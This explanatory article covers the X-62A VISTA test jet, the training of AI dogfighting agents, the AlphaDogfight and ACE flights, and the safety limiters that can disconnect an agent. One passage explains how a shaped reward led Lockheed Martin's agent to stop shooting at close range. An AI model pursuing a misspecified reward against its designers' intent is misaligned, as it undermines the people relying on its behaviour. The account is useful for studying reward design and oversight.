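# The X-62A VISTA flight tests and the 27 AI-flown intercepts of April 2026

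## The aircraft, its crew and the software that flies it

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, uses to test software that flies aircraft. In April 2026, an AI agent built by Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division, flew it through 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet trainer in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor to follow the target. The agent is a program that takes in flight data and issues the commands that steer the aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin disclosed the flights only on 4 August 2026.

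### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft. An in-flight simulator is a real aircraft whose computers make it respond to the controls like a different aircraft. A student test pilot can feel how a sluggish or unstable design handles in flight, with real accelerations, and return to normal F-16 handling if the aircraft becomes too hard to control. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*, that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise on aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities".

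Only one VISTA exists. General Dynamics, then the maker of the F-16, and the flight-research company Calspan created it from an F-16D taken from the production line late in assembly. It first flew on 9 April 1992, according to *VISTA*, a briefing by Thurling and Landers (2001), who managed the programme at the time. It made 95 flights in 1993 and 1994 with an engine nozzle that could swivel its thrust, followed by 63 flights to test the simulation system. The Air Force took delivery in January 1995 and moved the jet to Edwards in October 2000. Between those dates, it simulated the F-22, an Indian light fighter and the X-38, an uncrewed NASA re-entry vehicle.

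The aircraft was designated NF-16D for most of its life. The N marks a test aircraft with changes too extensive to reverse at a sensible cost. On 14 June 2021 the Air Force renamed it X-62A, which put it in the series of experimental aircraft that began with the Bell X-1. The Air Force Research Laboratory contributed $15 million to an accompanying upgrade, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The laboratory wanted to test software for Skyborg, its project for low-cost uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed ones.

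According to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023), Calspan provided a new version of the simulation system. Lockheed Martin provided the model-following algorithm, which lets the jet imitate other aircraft, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which lets outside software fly it. The upgraded aircraft first flew in September 2022, and that December an AI agent flew it for more than 17 hours over a series of tests.

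The Air Force owns the X-62A, and the Test Pilot School's research division manages the programme. Calspan staff still handle the jet on the ground, and a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* shows a Calspan crew towing it out on 22 April 2026. Lockheed Martin made the agent, the infrared sensor and the interface between the agent and the aircraft, and the figure of 27 intercepts comes from the company's own press release, *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The Air Force article, by Kohler, confirms the month, the sensor and the intercept of an airborne target, but gives no count. The interface also accepts other developers' software, and the school put a third-party agent on the jet in the same month.

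### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

Every F-16 has a flight control computer between the pilot and the control surfaces. The airframe has relaxed static stability by design, which makes it more manoeuvrable, but it will not return to steady flight after a disturbance without the computer's help. A pilot who moves the stick is only making a "request" to that computer, a term the test pilot Gregory Search relays in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An AI agent on the X-62A also makes requests, which enter through SACS.

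SACS gives the agent the aircraft's state, such as its attitude, speed and altitude, and turns the agent's output into commands that the layers below can use. The most detailed public account is *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, who connected safety software to SACS for five flights in September 2024. A human pilot made the requests on those flights instead of an agent, but the path was the same. The safety software sent SACS two numbers, a roll rate and a normal load factor. Roll rate is how fast the aircraft rotates about its nose-to-tail axis. Normal load factor is roughly the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight, which the pilot feels as "g". It is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn or a pull-up.

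Controlling these two quantities is enough to point an aircraft in almost any direction. Rolling tilts the lift to one side, and the load factor sets how strongly that lift bends the flight path. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor must be 1/cos φ, and the heading changes at a rate of g tan φ / V, where g is the acceleration of gravity and V is the speed. At 60 degrees of bank and 200 metres per second, the load factor is 2 g and the heading changes by about 5 degrees per second, so a 90-degree turn takes about 18 seconds.

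Controlling speed requires a third command, the throttle. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulation of the X-62A by commanding roll rate, load factor and the angle of the power lever. Search says that the dogfighting agents that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put on the jet from 2022 in its Air Combat Evolution programme used the stick, rudder and throttle. The two sets of commands are more alike than they look, because moving the stick in the X-62A requests a roll rate and a pitch rate (how fast the nose rises or falls). Search thinks an agent that moved the control surfaces directly would probably fail. Lockheed Martin did not specify in its announcement which commands its agent gave in April 2026.

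If an agent commands 3 g with the wings level at 200 metres per second, SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate. By the simplified equations that Singletary and colleagues used, the nose has to rise at between 5 and 6 degrees per second. SACS would pass on a roll rate command without converting it. The next layers calculate how far the elevator, ailerons and rudder must move to produce the motion, and the actuators move them.

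Singletary and colleagues call these the "lower layers". According to other descriptions, they consist of Calspan's simulation system, Lockheed Martin's model-following algorithm and the F-16's original flight control computer. In the 2001 version, which Thurling and Landers diagrammed, the simulation system sent five actuator commands through the flight control computer, where automatic monitors or the pilot could cut them off. A separate command went to the throttle.

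Model following lets the X-62A handle like another aircraft, such as a heavy transport. When a roll command arrives, the computer uses a mathematical model of the transport to calculate its response, which builds gradually to perhaps 10 degrees per second. It then moves the F-16's control surfaces to produce the same motion, and corrects them whenever the measured motion drifts from the model. The F-16 could roll many times faster, but the software limits it to the transport's rate.

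VISTA can imitate an aircraft that has different control surfaces. Thurling and Landers used the example of HiMAT, a remotely piloted NASA research aircraft from around 1980 that weighed 3,163 pounds and had canards, small surfaces ahead of the main wing. VISTA has no canards and can weigh more than 42,000 pounds at take-off. They plotted HiMAT's pitch response to a canard movement against VISTA's reproduction of that motion using its own surfaces. For those plots they used a simpler method than model following, which feeds the measured motion back through fixed multipliers. They noted that model following would extend the imitation to the full range of flight conditions, and warned that VISTA's actuators add a delay.

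This lets an AI agent practise in real flight with the handling of a drone that nobody has built yet. In 2023, M. Christopher Cotting, then the school's director of research, said the plan was to test AI techniques and new uncrewed designs in parallel.

### The two people aboard

The X-62A carries two people even when it is "AI-flown". They take off by hand, engage the agent for the part of the flight that calls for it, and can take back control at any moment. In the layout that Thurling and Landers describe, the "customer", whose experiment is being flown, sits in front and has little responsibility for the F-16 itself. The pilot in command sits behind, with all the primary controls.

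There are two ways for the software to lose control of the jet. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that a safety pilot is always aboard to disengage the simulation system, and that the aircraft can also disengage it on detecting an unsafe command. Both depend on the fact that the simulation system runs alongside the original flight control computer and never replaced it. Switch the experimental system off and an F-16 remains. (The software that Singletary and colleagues flew in 2024 is gentler, and adjusts a command as the jet nears a limit.)

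Some senior people have flown in the jet. An Air Force photograph in Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* shows it taking off on 16 April 2026 for a flight in HAVE HEAT, the campaign that produced the 27 intercepts. Rachel Kinard, the school's director of research, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, who commanded a flight test squadron, were aboard. Two years earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was the passenger while the jet manoeuvred under AI control at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed aircraft (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). SACS also allows control from the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, but a safety pilot still stays aboard.

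In 2001, long before anyone put a neural network on VISTA, Thurling and Landers proposed using it to test software for drones, and most of their reasons depended on having a pilot aboard. Unlike an uncrewed test aircraft, a crewed one doesn't need a system to destroy it or bring it down if it strays. A planning mistake wastes part of a flight in a crewed programme, but an uncrewed programme might lose its only aircraft. With a pilot aboard, testers can also push closer to the limits of what the software can handle, and other crewed aircraft can fly nearby with less risk.

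Because a pilot is there to catch errors, a run of flights without an accident is evidence about the agent and the pilot together. The number of takeovers would help separate the two, but neither Lockheed Martin nor Kohler reports how often, if ever, the crew disengaged the agent during the April 2026 intercepts.

### Training an agent

Engineers can write flight software as explicit rules. A simple autopilot measures the difference between the intended and actual headings and moves the controls in proportion. An F-16 system of this general kind, nicknamed "Death Claw", reportedly automated gun runs against ground targets with some success but was not practical against other aircraft. Air combat has too many situations to write a rule for each.

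Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. The agent acts in a simulation, and a formula turns the results into a score of points and penalties, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Over a great many attempts, this can produce a controller that copes with situations its designers never listed.

Search built a small example, an open-source training program called Tunnel. The agent flies a simulated F-16 down a straight tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide and high, and any contact with a wall ends the attempt. At each instant the agent receives an observation, which by default includes the distance to the nearest wall in a grid of directions, one every 3 degrees, and 16 numbers for the aircraft's own state. Search later reduced the observation to 36 numbers, the last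 four distance readings in each of nine directions, with no state data. The agent's actions are inputs to the pilot's controls: stick, throttle and rudder.

A designer has to express what the agent should do as a numerical reward. The reward could, for example, give one point for every metre of progress and subtract a thousand for hitting a wall. An agent with that reward may well end up skimming the wall at full speed, because near misses carry no penalty. To make it keep a comfortable margin, the designer has to add a penalty for being close to the wall.

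Designers also choose what an agent observes. Until the April 2026 intercepts changed that input, the X-62A's agents had an easy version of the problem. Search noted in 2025 that they received the other aircraft's position and motion as processed data, fewer than 100 values, so they did not have to find their opponent with a sensor. A real sensor might deliver megabits every second, with gaps and false readings.

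Agents do nearly all their learning in simulation, since thousands of crashes there cost nothing. How much of the behaviour survives the move to the real aircraft is the question of sim-to-real transfer. Singletary and colleagues ran into a small, clear case of the difference, though with no learned agent involved. Their model of the X-62A had the load factor N approach the commanded value u according to

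dN/dt = (u − N) / τ

where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the aircraft responds. Under this equation N can never overshoot a steady command, so a cap of 4 g on the command should also cap the aircraft at 4 g. In flight the measured load factor went past the limit by fractions of a g, which they put down to a delay in the actuators. A fraction of a g did no harm. But an agent that had learned, from the equation alone, to fly exactly at a limit would break that limit in the air.

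Teams therefore approach a flight in stages. Search describes the build-up for Air Combat Evolution as simulation with software alone, then simulation with hardware in the loop, then flight in the jet. In the air, testers divide each flight into test points, each a planned condition or manoeuvre flown to collect one result. One test point in September 2024 required the pilot to pull hard on the stick and ask for far more g than the software allowed. Singletary and colleagues completed 14 test points in their five flights, just under three a flight. The HAVE HEAT crews averaged a little over three intercepts a flight.

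## 2020 to 2024: from simulated dogfights to a crewed opponent

The dogfighting agents that DARPA put on the X-62A grew out of a simulated contest. The agency began Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to build pilots' trust in software that could handle a dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other) while the pilot directs the wider battle. Before paying for flights, DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to run the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight at all.

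### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams entered: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They had less than a year to develop their agents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL built the simulator and a range of practice opponents. The simplest serious one, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "Bud-FSM" ran a scripted response to each state of the fight. For example, if an attacker was closing from behind, it might slow sharply to make the attacker overshoot.

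APL's best opponent, AlphaMav0, learned by self-play, in which the newest version of an agent fights saved copies of earlier versions. Once the newest version wins often enough, the training software saves a copy of it too, so the next version faces a harder set of opponents.

The final ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the teams' agents fought APL's agents, and on the second they fought one another. The top four competed in a knockout on the third day. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) lists Aurora third and PhysicsAI fourth.

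Heron's agent then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who wore a virtual-reality headset. Banger was a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot who had recently graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, its developers report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2022). So at least two quite different agents could win every fight against an expert under these rules.

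The rules matter a good deal here. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and neither side fired simulated shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. The damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. That gives 1 at 500 feet and one half at 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost when its "health" ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and if neither happened in time the fight was a draw. The cone is narrow, about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and only 17 feet across at 500, so the scoring favoured very precise pointing.

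### How Lockheed Martin's agent learned to fight

Pope and colleagues used reward shaping, which means giving the agent points for intermediate steps that a fighter pilot would recognise as progress. An agent could in principle learn from the damage score alone, but an untrained one moves the controls more or less at random and will almost never bring a two-degree cone onto another fighter, so it would have almost no points to learn from.

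They also used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides the work among several policies. A policy is a learned rule that turns an observation into an action, in this case a neural network. Their agent, PHANG-MAN, had three low-level policies, each trained to fight in a particular style, and a selector that switched between them.

Most of the rewards depend on two angles, both of which pilots want to keep small. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, so it is zero when the agent points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle is measured from the opponent's tail and is zero when the agent is directly behind.

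The "control zone" policy learned to get behind an opponent and stay there. Its main reward was

(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

where θ is the track angle and φ the adverse angle, each divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1. S is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1 as the agent moves from behind the opponent's wings to ahead of them. Behind the wings S is close to 0, and the reward is about 1 − θ: a full point for aiming straight at the opponent and less for aiming elsewhere. Ahead of the wings S is close to 1, the two θ terms cancel, and the agent loses a point wherever its nose is pointing. The only way to gain from this term is to work round to the tail.

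Further terms rewarded closing in from behind and penalised getting so close that the agent might overshoot. A gun term rewarded keeping the opponent within one degree of the agent's nose at a useful range, and a matching penalty applied when the opponent did the same to the agent. The agent lost up to 4 points for flying too low. Under the published formula, that penalty is negligible at 1,400 feet and close to its maximum at 1,200, which gave the agent a margin above the 1,000-foot floor.

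The rewards for the "aggressive shooter" and "conservative shooter" policies had no position term. Both policies lost points for a large track angle, whichever side of the opponent they were on, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. The aggressive shooter earned more for closer shots. The conservative shooter earned the same across most of the gun's range, which taught it to hold a scoring position even when each shot did little damage.

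Pope and colleagues trained all of these networks with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning method. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. The policy is trying to maximise the total over time of

r + αH

where r is the reward at each step, H measures how varied the policy's actions are, and α sets how much that variety is worth. The second term keeps the agent exploring, so that it does not settle on the first trick that works.

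During a fight, the selector chooses one of the three policies every tenth of a second. The chosen policy issues five successive sets of commands to the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle before the next choice. Pope and colleagues plotted one match in which PHANG-MAN fought the conservative shooter flying alone. PHANG-MAN overshot its opponent after about 10 seconds, recovered, and had its guns on target from about 22 to 26 seconds.

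The low-level policies took up to a month to train. Pope and colleagues then froze them and spent up to a week training the selector with a reward closer to the contest's scoring. Freezing the policies kept their behaviour from changing while the selector learned to use them.

This arrangement also made the agent give more weight to later rewards. Every network discounts future reward by 1 per cent per decision. A low-level policy makes 50 decisions a second, so a reward five seconds away is worth only about 8 per cent of an immediate one. The selector makes ten decisions a second, so the same reward is worth about 60 per cent. It can therefore give up a poor shot now for a better position later, which would be hard for a low-level policy to learn.

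The agent trained against a curriculum of opponents, beginning with only easy scripted ones. Once it was winning more often than losing, Pope and colleagues added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, individual low-level policies, and imitations of other teams' agents, for about thirty opponents in all. The training software then scheduled more fights against the opponents the agent struggled with, but gave every opponent at least 0.2 per cent of the fights so that the agent still practised old skills.

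Test results for thirteen versions of the agent show how much this improved it. Each version fought 300 matches, 100 against each of three opponents. The first won 52 more than it lost. The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final won 191, lost 57 and drew the rest, a margin of 134. All three opponents were Lockheed Martin's own, though the team had picked them to resemble rivals' earlier agents.

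### Why it lost to Heron

Heron's agent flew straight at PHANG-MAN and kept shooting. In most of their fights PHANG-MAN did not survive the first head-on exchange, and Heron's agent often won with very little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots, but from farther away, where they did less damage. Within about 800 feet, PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and start manoeuvring for the next pass.

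Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their own choices were responsible. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten in training to make the fights last longer, so the agent usually had another pass to prepare for. They had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's observations, so it could not tell when one more hit would win.

Their equations suggest that the gun reward was a further cause. It fades out below 1,000 feet, and at 800 feet it is less than 2 per cent of its full value. The contest's damage formula gives 0.88 per second at that distance, close to the maximum. An agent trained on this reward therefore had almost no incentive to keep shooting at the distances where its shots would have done the most damage. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour, and for AlphaMav0 they relied on self-play and a curriculum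 instead.

One smaller problem foreshadowed the difficulty of moving from the simulator to a real aircraft. When Pope and colleagues ran the same trained network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences compounded until some wins became losses. Rounding the inputs and outputs fixed the problem, but a real aircraft differs from its simulation by far more than one part in a million.

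### What the simulator supplied for free

The agents' greatest advantage was exact data about the opponent. Fifty times a second, the simulator sent each agent the other aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation, with no sensor noise, whether that aircraft was in front of it or directly behind. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the aiming of Heron's agent "superhuman", but pointed out that such perfect information never exists in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020).

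APL tried to reduce the human pilot's disadvantage. The headset displayed distance, closing speed and the angle to the target, and an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. But Banger had to read those displays while flying, whereas the agent received similar information as numbers it could use immediately.

The simulated gun was also easier to use than a real one. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot must aim ahead of a crossing target, but the simulated gun only had to point at it. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and the altitude floor, but not collision, as ways to lose a fight, which made a head-on attack much less risky than it would be in a real aircraft. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the AI had beaten the pilot consistently "in this limited environment", which seems a fair description of the result. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight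 Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he presented the win mainly as a way to earn fighter pilots' respect.

Lockheed Martin's team listed changes to make before flying a real aircraft, including giving the agent imperfect and partial information and using domain randomisation. This technique varies the simulated physics and scenarios during training so that the agent copes with differences it meets in flight.

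### December 2022: a real jet against simulated opponents

ACE was supposed to move next to small drones and then to a full-sized fighter. The upgraded X-62A let DARPA skip the drones, which saved a year or more, according to Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme manager. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers whose agents flew: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in AlphaDogfight, and Shield AI had bought another entrant, Heron Systems, in 2021.

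The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some were for its own project, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, which had agents for combat beyond visual range, in which opponents are too far apart to see each other. The ACE agents flew dogfights. If Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 17 hours under AI control covers the same 12 flights, the average is about an hour and 25 minutes per flight, shared among several agents.

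In both projects, a computer simulated the opponent while the X-62A manoeuvred in real air. The two could not collide, and the agent still did not need to find its opponent with a sensor. But the agent's own aircraft now responded as a real F-16 does, and the agent had to stay within the boundaries of real airspace.

Johns Hopkins APL wrote an extra layer of software, the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, so that several companies' agents could work on one jet. According to APL, the software connects the agents to the aircraft, and APL also supplied simulated weapons, training rules and the communication links that let the pilots and the ground team follow what was happening. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. The X-62A's safety system can disconnect an agent regardless of its code, so the research laboratory's team could also fly an agent, change it based on the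 data and fly it again within hours, without raising new questions about whether the aircraft was safe to fly.

Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulation, without specifying them. The team had expected differences and wanted to measure them. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, later said that until you actually fly, "it's all guesswork". Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard...* that after each round of flying, the team put the flight data back into the simulator and trained the agents further.

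Researchers separately studied whether pilots would trust the agents. Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. The researchers used the readings to help judge whether a pilot with other tasks was really leaving the dogfight to the software.

### September 2023: a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA and the Air Force did not disclose this until the following April, when DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first within-visual-range tests of an AI-flown F-16 against a human-piloted one.

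The team started with defensive set-ups, in which the X-62A had to evade an attacker, then moved to offensive ones, and finally had the two jets fly at each other nose to nose. The defensive set-ups probably came first because the human pilot behind the X-62A largely controlled the distance between the jets. In the nose-to-nose passes, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

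The 1,200 miles an hour is almost certainly the speed at which the two jets were closing on each other, with each flying at roughly half that. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, described the figure as "closure". *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives it as Mach 2, apparently as the speed of the aircraft. At that closing speed the jets would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second, so a safety pilot would have had very little time to notice and correct a wrong turn.

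Kohler reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* places those flights in three test periods from December 2022 to September 2023, with the agents reprogrammed almost daily. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, all 21 came before the dogfights. Either way, the total does not show how many flights had a crewed opponent.

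The changes average nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The 21 flights tested agents from several developers, and each agent kept changing, so a good result on one day was limited evidence of how well the software flown next would perform.

Some of the preparation made the agents more cautious. Hefron said that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but without any rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the live flights. The agents also had to obey the training rules that keep mock combat safe between human pilots. An official in DARPA's video about the programme said that the agents never broke these rules, which is informative because the programme descended from agents that won by charging head-on.

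Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them. This is better evidence than exists for the April 2026 intercepts, but it covers only disconnections by the pilots. The X-62A can also disconnect an agent automatically, and neither Kohler nor Hefron said how often that happened.

DARPA and the Air Force have still not released a win-loss record, and DARPA's later summary of the programme gives no result. When reporters asked who won, Hefron said the question did not capture "the nuance of the testing", which was meant to show that AI agents could be tested safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024). Valpiani cited national security as the reason for not disclosing the result. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9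 per cent of its engagements, but he did not say against whom or how many of them took place outside a simulator.

### Kendall's flight, 2 May 2024

The fullest account of how the agents performed comes from Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the front seat for about an hour on 2 May 2024. APL and its partners had been testing the system for the flight since April.

Kendall described the procedure at a conference a few days later, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) reported. The crew flew ten or a dozen set-ups, each a separate test point, with three different agents. For each one, Kendall pressed a button on the stick to hand control to the agent, which then tried to reach a position for a short-range missile or gun shot. Neither jet fired a weapon. Copp, who watched the flight for the Associated Press, reported forces of 5 g and less than 1,000 feet between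 the two jets, half the closest distance officially given for 2023.

The opposing pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience. Kendall called the result "roughly an even fight" and thought the AI would have done better against someone less experienced. This is far from 5–0, but the comparison is loose. A dozen set-ups divided among three agents is about four each, all against one pilot, and Kendall was a strong supporter of the programme. He also said that the technology was "not quite ready yet". Copp, however, was told that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat. Both accounts could be true of different agents, but this can't be checked without the scores.

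After landing, Kendall told Copp that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use.

Kendall, Copp and Task & Purpose all describe the opponent as a crewed F-16. The U.S. Air Force wrote that the agents responded to a "simulated threat", which presumably means a real aircraft playing the enemy rather than another computer-generated opponent. The Air Force also said that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the entire test flight. That most likely refers to the test points, since the crew normally takes off by hand.

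### How the agents knew where the F-16 was

In both the 2023 dogfights and Kendall's flight, the F-16 reported its own position, so the agents did not have to find their opponent. Hefron explained this in April 2024, when Brian Everstine of *Aviation Week* asked how the agents kept track of the other jet. In remarks published by The War Zone, Hefron said the plan for ACE had always been to use a data link. The team therefore fitted pods to both aircraft. The F-16's pod sent information about its state to the X-62A, and the agents received it as part of their observations.

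Cubic (2024), which made the pods, confirms this. Its equipment, built for air combat training, gave the X-62A's AI a precise record of where the aircraft were at each moment. A photograph Cubic published of Kendall's flight shows the pods on both jets.

Hefron disagreed that this gave the agents the truth. "There is still noise in that data," he said, adding that it was not as clean as in a simulation. At the same briefing, Valpiani described an aircraft that "receives perfect state data". The two differed mostly in emphasis, since the agents received data directly from the opponent, with small errors and perhaps some delay.

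Small errors matter at these speeds. If the F-16 is crossing in front of the X-62A at 600 miles an hour, 3,000 feet away, and the data is a tenth of a second old, the F-16 has moved 88 feet and its reported direction is off by about 1.7 degrees. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an error of one degree was enough to miss. An agent can correct for much of this by projecting the position forward from the reported velocity, but this works less well when the other pilot is turning hard.

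A real enemy would not send its position, and finding a nearby fighter is hard for a machine. The War Zone notes that a nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and that an ordinary camera does not directly measure distance. In a turning fight, the opponent is outside that cone much of the time, and the X-62A had no set of sensors that could track it in every direction.

Valpiani defended the data link as a way to change one thing at a time. The link supplied the opponent's position, so the team could study how the agents flew and how the real jet differed from the simulation without wondering whether a sensor error had caused a bad manoeuvre. This is sound test practice, but the dogfights did not test whether the agents could find a target. The infrared flights of April 2026 were the first to test that.

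## 2024: software that keeps the jet within set limits

In the 2022 and 2023 flights, the X-62A's only automatic response to an agent that came too close to a limit was to disconnect it. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew the jet with Guardrails, software that lets the flight continue. As the aircraft nears a limit, Guardrails mixes a growing share of a safe command into the one it receives. Software that checks commands from a pilot or agent and alters those that would break a set limit is called a safety filter or runtime assurance.

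### Why testing the agent is not enough

An engineer can work out what a conventional autopilot will do by reading its rules. A learned agent is a neural network, and the numbers inside it mean very little to a reader, so the main way to find out how it behaves is to run it.

Testing alone would take far too long to show that a system that could kill someone is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the civil aviation standard for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) says conventional methods might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous controller is safe. Developers would also have to repeat much of that testing whenever they changed the agent, and in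 Air Combat Evolution they changed it almost daily.

The alternative is to put a separate, simpler program between the agent and the aircraft. Engineers must verify that program thoroughly, but they don't have to repeat the work whenever the agent changes. The separation matters because a program that shared the agent's code could share its mistakes. Kohler reports that machine learning was historically off limits in flight-critical systems, partly because nothing independent could control it.

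A limiter protects only against dangers that someone has specified as limits. It can stop an agent from flying into the ground, but not from choosing the wrong aircraft to follow. Hobbs and colleagues also warned in a 2021 tutorial that a limiter does not remove the need for some confidence in the agent.

### Switching to a fixed recovery

The F-16 already has a well-proven limiter for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery from the jet's current position. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the jet is clear.

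In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved at least 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

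The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because an unnecessary takeover can itself be dangerous. One pilot also told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how long the system could wait, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted.

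The X-62A's own limiter also works by switching. The Air Current reports that it dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. William Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in Air Combat Evolution, said "things still look like they're going bad initially" after a trip, before they improve. The school left the trips unchanged when it put AI on the jet. Gray said every flight test had therefore been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

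Switching control to the limiter works well in an emergency, but when an agent is supposed to fly near its limits, each switch interrupts the test. If the limiter instead returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the agent may head straight back to the limit, and control can pass rapidly back and forth between them. Engineers call this chatter, and it makes the flight rough and can wear out the actuators.

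### How Guardrails measures safety

Suppose the jet must stay above 10,000 feet, and it is at 11,000 feet, descending at 300 feet per second. An obvious measure of safety is the jet's height above the floor, which is 1,000 feet. This height is a safety function, h, which is positive inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.

But the jet can't stop descending instantly, so it has less room than h indicates. Guardrails therefore uses a backup manoeuvre, a recovery chosen in advance. Suppose the recovery slows the descent evenly to zero over 5 seconds. The jet then descends at an average of 150 feet per second, so it loses 750 feet and levels off with 250 feet to spare. This takes a pull-up of about 2.9 g.

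If the jet were descending at 500 feet per second, the same 5-second recovery would lose 1,250 feet. Starting the recovery 1,000 feet above the floor would be too late, because the jet would drop 250 feet below the floor.

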